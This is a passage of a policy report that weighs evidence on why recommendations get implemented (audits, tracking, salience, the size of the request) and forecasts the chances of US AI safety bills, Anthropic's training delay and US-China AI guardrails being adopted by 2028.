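Officials who expect somebody to ask about a recommendation have a reason to work on it. The best example is Frances Fragos Townsend, who pressed US agencies on the Robb-Silberman proposals on behalf of the president. But the NTSB tracked its companion recommendations on charter operators in the same way, and the FAA adopted one and resisted two. GAO's checks do not guarantee prompt action either. In testimony published as the Mercatus Center's *Implementing Solutions*, a former GAO managing director complained that agencies often fail to act on audit recommendations in time, and that the data on their actions are not transparent.

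Comparing tracked with untracked recommendations also doesn't isolate the effect of tracking, because the bodies that track differ in other ways. GAO and the NTSB are permanent, have staff for the work and deal with the same agencies year after year. A disbanded inquiry has none of these advantages, so its recommendations might still go unimplemented even if someone tracked them.

Experiments can remove this problem by randomizing who gets checked. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Raising the government audit rate from the usual 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Olken measured missing spending by comparing the official costs with independent engineers' estimates. Getting more villagers to take part in monitoring had little average effect.

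*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011) finds that temporarily raising Brazilian local governments' annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points reduced corruption in procurement. J-PAL's *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits* reviews 20 randomised evaluations and finds that publicity and incentives for honesty make audits more effective.

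These experiments are good evidence that the prospect of an independent check changes what officials do. However, the auditors were looking for missing money and broken rules, which can get officials punished, while declining a recommendation breaks no rule. The results support tracking recommendations when outsiders verify the work and failure has consequences. They are much less informative about a public list of self-reported progress, such as the British government's new record of inquiry recommendations.

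Checks can also push people towards whatever the checkers examine least. The Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire?* summarises research in which audits in Chile led public buyers to use fewer auctions and more direct contracts, and prices rose substantially for some products. In a milder case described by UPR Info, the UN has no official follow-up between reviews, and some governments seem to rush to tick off recommendations as the next review approaches, without dealing with the causes of the problem.

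None of these experiments tested whether recipients are more likely to implement a recommendation because somebody follows up on it. An audit office could test this fairly cheaply by choosing half of its recommendations at random for a follow-up visit after one year, then checking whether each of its recommendations had been implemented after two years. The same design could test the reminders that ideas42 proposed in Kosovo.

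### Political salience

Public attention makes it harder for politicians to refuse recommendations. The Hart-Rudman proposal for a homeland security agency and the proposal to close part of helicopter Route 4 each succeeded only after a disaster.

Each disaster drew attention and also proved that the danger was real. A scandal that drew great attention without revealing anything new would separate the effect of attention from the effect of proof, but none of the eight cases includes one.

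There is little statistical evidence on attention. Monk's *A statistical analysis of government responses to committee reports* covers Australian parliamentary reports from between the 2001 and 2004 elections. The government accepted at least one recommendation from 63.2% of the reports that asked for new action. Press coverage was among the features most strongly correlated with this result, along with committee type, agreement between the parties and the number of recommendations.

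The last of these shows a weakness in the measure. If a government had an independent 20% chance of accepting each recommendation, a report with two recommendations would have a 36% chance of at least one success, and a report with ten an 89% chance. Journalists may also be more interested in long reports on big subjects, so the correlation with press coverage could partly reflect length.

Attention can also mobilise a proposal's opponents, as it may have done with California's SB 1047.

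Public attention seems to help most when a single vote or signature settles the matter, as with creating a department or closing a helicopter route. Work that needs money and staff every year has to continue after that attention fades. The 9/11 Commission got the intelligence director it recommended within five months, but in 2026 the government had still not finished the biometric system the commission recommended for recording travellers' departures.

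However, states can later accept recommendations they first refused. Denmark noted 51 UPR recommendations in 2011 rather than accepting them, then accepted 20 of them three years later. UPR Info attributes such reversals to changes in domestic politics or to pressure from campaigners and national human rights bodies.

### How the size of the ask compares

The evidence is stronger for the size of the requested change than for any of the four predictors. Size was the most clearly significant feature in Caygill's regression, and no study of the four predictors discussed here gives an estimate for recommendations that is both as large and as precise.

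In three pairs of recommendations, the same adviser sent the same recipient a smaller and a larger request, and the smaller one did better. The pairs are voice recorders for new and for existing aircraft, the Route 4 closure and the ADS-B In requirement, and METR's requests to Anthropic for edits and for new evidence. Because the adviser and recipient were the same within each pair, differences in tracking, authority or public attention are poor explanations for the results.

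Journalists have also blamed cost for the FAA's record. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined the 1,396 aviation recommendations that the NTSB had sent the agency since 2000. For nearly 25% of them, the NTSB had either closed the recommendation as unacceptable or replaced it after later crashes. The headline attributes the delays to costs and competing priorities. But the FAA didn't necessarily refuse the recommendations that were replaced, so this figure doesn't measure how often cost was decisive.

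The size of a request does not fully predict whether it is implemented. Congress agreed to reorganise the intelligence agencies, which was an enormous request, while most agencies did not fill in a five-question template. Enough public pressure can overcome resistance to a large request, and even an easy request can fail when it is unclear who is responsible for it.

Whether the recipient already wants to act may matter more than the size of the request. In the UPR data, governments acted on 66% of the pledges they volunteered, 55% of the recommendations they accepted and 19% of those they noted. The 36-point gap between accepted and noted recommendations is wider than the 29-point gap between requests to continue a policy and requests for specific action. But governments choose their own pledges and are probably readier to accept easy recommendations, so these figures partly reflect the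 size of the request. A government that refuses a recommendation may still act later. China did not accept the recommendations on capital punishment it received in 2009, but two years later it abolished the death penalty for 13 of the 68 crimes that carried it.

Judging a request's size after the outcome is known also risks circular reasoning. OpenAI declined to publish its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, though doing so would have taken little effort. It is reasonable to call this a large request because it would have limited the company's freedom, but that is suspiciously easy to say after the refusal. If every refused request counts as large, no refusal can be evidence against size as a predictor. Caygill's scale largely avoids this problem by grading the kind of action, but it doesn't capture requests that are easy to carry out and still unwelcome. Graders should also record any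 loss of freedom, before they know the outcome.

Even with that reservation, size best predicts whether a recipient will agree. It is less helpful for predicting whether a recipient that has agreed will finish the work. Most of the agencies that agreed with GAO's AI recommendations, for example, had implemented none of them 19 months later. A capable recipient and independent checks are more likely to matter at this stage.

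## Which current AI proposals are likely to be taken up

The size of a request best predicts whether its recipient will agree, so it is the first thing to consider when judging the AI proposals under debate in December 2026. By then, members of Congress had written three serious bills on the most advanced AI models, Anthropic had delayed training its next model, and the American and Chinese presidents had just discussed joint guardrails. The earlier cases support a ranking of these proposals better than they support exact probabilities, so this section rates each proposal as very unlikely (below 10%), unlikely (10–30%), uncertain (30–60%) or likely (above 60%) to be taken up by the end of 2028. That date was chosen because the next two-year Congress finishes a few days later.

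### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, would require the least of developers. Independent organisations would evaluate models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. The original July version, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), would have had the largest developers hire a licensed organisation to continually assess how well they controlled catastrophic risks. An assessor who found an imminent danger would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then have suspended the model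 for up to 45 days, or for 90 days at a time after a fuller finding.

The July version would also have overridden state laws such as California's SB 53. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision would not override state laws and has no Republican sponsor, although Trahan is still talking to Obernolte. The bill may have lost its Republican support because the override was removed, but other revisions could also explain the loss.

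Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The government already does something similar informally. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Trump administration then approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The MONITOR Act would turn such requests into a legal requirement, which a later president could not simply drop.

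The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most demanding proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", though it doesn't specify a maximum rate.

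The draft's only Republican backer is Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy praised the draft's clear rules, its outside checks on companies and the room it leaves for states. She did not mention limits on capability growth, so she may support the draft mainly for its milder parts.

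Public concern about AI has so far led to more bills than votes in Congress. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes a Republican and a Democratic senator pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September. Other senators wanted an AI "kill switch" or a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

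Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, so sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats take control of Congress that month. One of them, Maria Cantwell, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee and has published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

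### A training delay and talks with China

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues.

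The delay is a company's promise about its own conduct, but many people in the industry want something broader. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is a much smaller request than an immediate slowdown, since the tools would only make it possible to slow down later.

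The US-Chinese proposal is the least defined. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China said that AI should remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. In September, the US had announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing incidents.

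### Scores and likelihoods

The proposals score as follows on the scale in the first section. A bill is addressed to Congress, which has to pass it before anyone else must comply.

| Proposal | Specificity | Named addressee | Tracking | Salience | Size of the ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MONITOR Act | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SAFE AI Act draft | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
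| Anthropic's delay | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| US-Chinese guardrails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 |

The three bills get the same scores for the same reasons. Each describes the powers Congress would create but sets no date for a vote, so it scores 1 for specificity. Congress normally needs the president's signature, which limits the addressee score to 1. Each bill scores 2 for tracking because anyone can check its progress in the official record, and 2 for salience because AI safety has had national attention for months. All three get the top grade for size because they need new legislation.

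Anthropic named a minimum delay, but "improve security and alignment" is too open-ended for outsiders to tell whether the company has succeeded, so specificity scores 1. The company can act alone (2), and no regular public record shows when developers start training runs (0). Anthropic made the decision while AI was receiving sustained national attention (2). A six-week delay takes time and money but doesn't permanently limit the company's freedom, so size scores 1.

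The guardrails score 0 for specificity because Trump gave no details, and 1 for addressee because each government needs the other's consent. Nobody publishes a regular record of progress, which scores 0, and a presidential summit attracts plenty of attention, which scores 2. The score for size depends on what the two governments mean by "guardrails". Continuing to talk would score 0, and a lasting limit on military AI or on training would score 2.

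The three bills can be ranked by their contents, though not by the scale. A law with a regulator, evaluations and power to block models would meet the main aims of the FRONTIER Act. The other two bills add demands to that structure, so a law that includes them has to be less likely than one with the structure alone.

| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Likelihood | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
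| Law creating a federal regulator, evaluations and power to block models | Unlikely | Obernolte or other Republicans sponsoring it | A weaker law that satisfies Congress |
| Law requiring approval before release | Very unlikely | A harmful release that informal checks missed | Companies continuing to delay releases when asked |
| Law placing government evaluators inside companies | Very unlikely | Several developers accepting them voluntarily | A leak of trade secrets by an evaluator |
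| Law allowing limits on capability growth | Very unlikely | An accident traced to automated AI research | Signs that China is catching up |
| Anthropic waits until January to start pretraining | Likely | Security work taking longer than planned | A strong new model from a rival in December |
| Another leading developer delays training by at least six weeks for safety | Unlikely | A joint announcement by several companies | Anthropic losing customers because of its delay |
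| Written US-Chinese statement on human control of AI | Uncertain | Named officials working to a deadline | A trade or military dispute |
| US-Chinese limits on AI development that each side can check | Very unlikely | A reliable way to verify training runs | Either side refusing inspections |

Anthropic will probably keep its promise to wait, because only weeks remain and it needs nobody's permission. Its rivals have made no such promise and could gain customers in the meantime. In February, Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its commitment to pause. A US-Chinese statement on human control would mostly repeat what both governments already say they believe, but limits on development would require each to give up freedom and trust the other's evidence.

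### One forecast, step by step

The outcome in the first row of the table is a federal law, under any name, that creates a frontier AI regulator, sets up evaluations and lets the government block dangerous models.

The forecast needs a reference class, a group of similar past cases with a known success rate. Tama's national-security commissions are a closer match than all bills in Congress, because they often proposed major reforms and he checked for adoption within two years, about the length of the forecast. The government adopted roughly 31% of recommendations from commissions without a crisis and half of those from crisis commissions. AI has caused alarming incidents but no disaster comparable to September 11, so the starting rate should lie between these figures. The rate for bills is less useful because many never had serious backing. Members of Congress introduce well over 10,000 in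 a two-year term and pass about 350 Acts, or less than 4%.

The next step adjusts for size. Caygill found that the British government accepted 39% of all committee requests but only 17% of requests to amend an Act substantially, which is 0.44 times the overall rate. Applying the same ratio gives:

low estimate = 31% × 0.44 ≈ 14%

high estimate = 50% × 0.44 = 22%

Adoption is more likely because the sponsors of three bills agree on the basic structure, several states already require part of it, and the government has been clearing some models informally. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats cannot pass one alone, and Trump could veto one that passes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that included the power to block models but would also have overridden state laws. Legislators may therefore agree on the regulator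 but not on whether to override state laws. These considerations roughly cancel out, but they are hard to weigh, so a wider range of 10–30% makes sense.

Even that range may be too narrow. Tama's averages are only approximate, and the size adjustment assumes that Congress treats large requests much as British ministers do. Commissions probably make larger requests than British committees do. If so, their rates already reflect some of the resistance to large requests, and the adjustment lowers the estimates too much. Someone who gave more weight to the 4% rate for all bills could reasonably arrive at an estimate below 10%. A disaster could quickly make any of these estimates too low.

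A new law is more likely to pass than to have evaluations running under it by the end of 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave the regulator 180 days to write three important sets of rules, and federal agencies have often missed such deadlines on AI.

### Rules that arrive after the technology has changed

Aviation investigators can wait several years for a rule because the aircraft will probably still be flying. AI models change much faster. METR measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 109 days. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

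The number of doublings in a delay is its length in days divided by 109. If the pace stayed constant, some of the waits discussed so far would look like this:

| Wait | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| 180-day rulemaking deadline in the July FRONTIER Act | 1.6 | 3 times |
| 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply | 5 | 32 times |
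| 958 days, the start of the middle third of closed aviation recommendations | 9 | About 430 times |
| 1,766 days, the end of that middle third | 16 | About 70,000 times |

After 18 months, a 27-hour horizon would have become 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. After 1,766 days, it would exceed 900 years of full-time work. Testing a model on tasks that long isn't practical, and the trend may well slow down or speed up long before then. A model's danger also doesn't rise in proportion to its time horizon. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning that a rule written for today's models could be obsolete by the time it applies.

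Anthropic's six-week wait doesn't delay the whole industry by six weeks, because other companies can keep training. In a December response to Amodei, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the wait would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Letting a regulator update the technical details can reduce the timing problem. The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and let the regulator raise that threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it if smaller models became dangerous. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, which partly makes up for its 18-month wait, but Hashim and colleagues still consider the wait the draft's biggest problem.

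The executive branch can move faster. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, while Illinois will not require its audits until 2028. But the instruction may not survive a change of president, just as Biden's AI order did not.

### Is AI too different for the comparison?

Success rates from transport and child protection may be a poor guide to AI. Many AI proposals concern harms that have not happened, and countries compete over advanced AI in a way they do not compete over cockpit recorders. AI companies also sometimes ask for regulation themselves, which could make large requests easier to pass than the older cases suggest.

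These differences are a good reason to distrust the percentages but a weaker reason to reject the ranking. The AI cases, such as California's two bills, show the same resistance to large requests. The comparison is also about how legislators and companies respond to requests, and the people being asked are often similar even when the technology is new.

Congress could soon provide a direct test of whether the size of a proposed change matters as much in AI as elsewhere. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their own successors, while the draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit the growth of those capabilities. Both bills concern the same danger, involve the same agency and appeared in the same year. If size matters as much in AI, Congress should be more willing to pass the monitoring bill. Passing the limits first would be strong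 evidence against the ranking.

### Would aiming for adoption weaken the advice?

If advisers want a high implementation rate, they may ask only for what politicians and companies will accept. Some current proposals already fall short of what safety groups consider essential. In September more than a dozen organisations sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Their minimum demands included binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act, the most achievable of the three bills, does not meet that minimum because it leaves states free but includes no binding federal standards.

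The objection is right that an implementation rate is a bad target. Advisers who care about safety should also consider how much good a proposal would do:

expected benefit = chance of adoption × benefit if adopted

Suppose a modest proposal has a 60% chance of adoption and would prevent one unit of harm, while a demanding one has a 10% chance and would prevent ten units. Their expected benefits are 0.6 and 1.0, so the demanding proposal is the better choice even though it probably won't be adopted. The benefits are hard to estimate because nobody has yet measured how much harm a licensing system or a limit on capability growth would prevent.

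The formula also leaves out how one law affects the next. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in the autumn. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. That could happen if Congress decided it had dealt with the problem. Illinois adopted compulsory audits less than a year after California passed a law without them, which is some evidence against this fear. But the two laws came from different legislatures, and a weak federal law might also override state laws.

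Advisers can publish the full set of measures they think safety requires, mark which ones the recipient could adopt immediately, and draft the rest as legal text. Congress may want those drafts later, as it did with the Hart-Rudman proposal for a homeland security agency.
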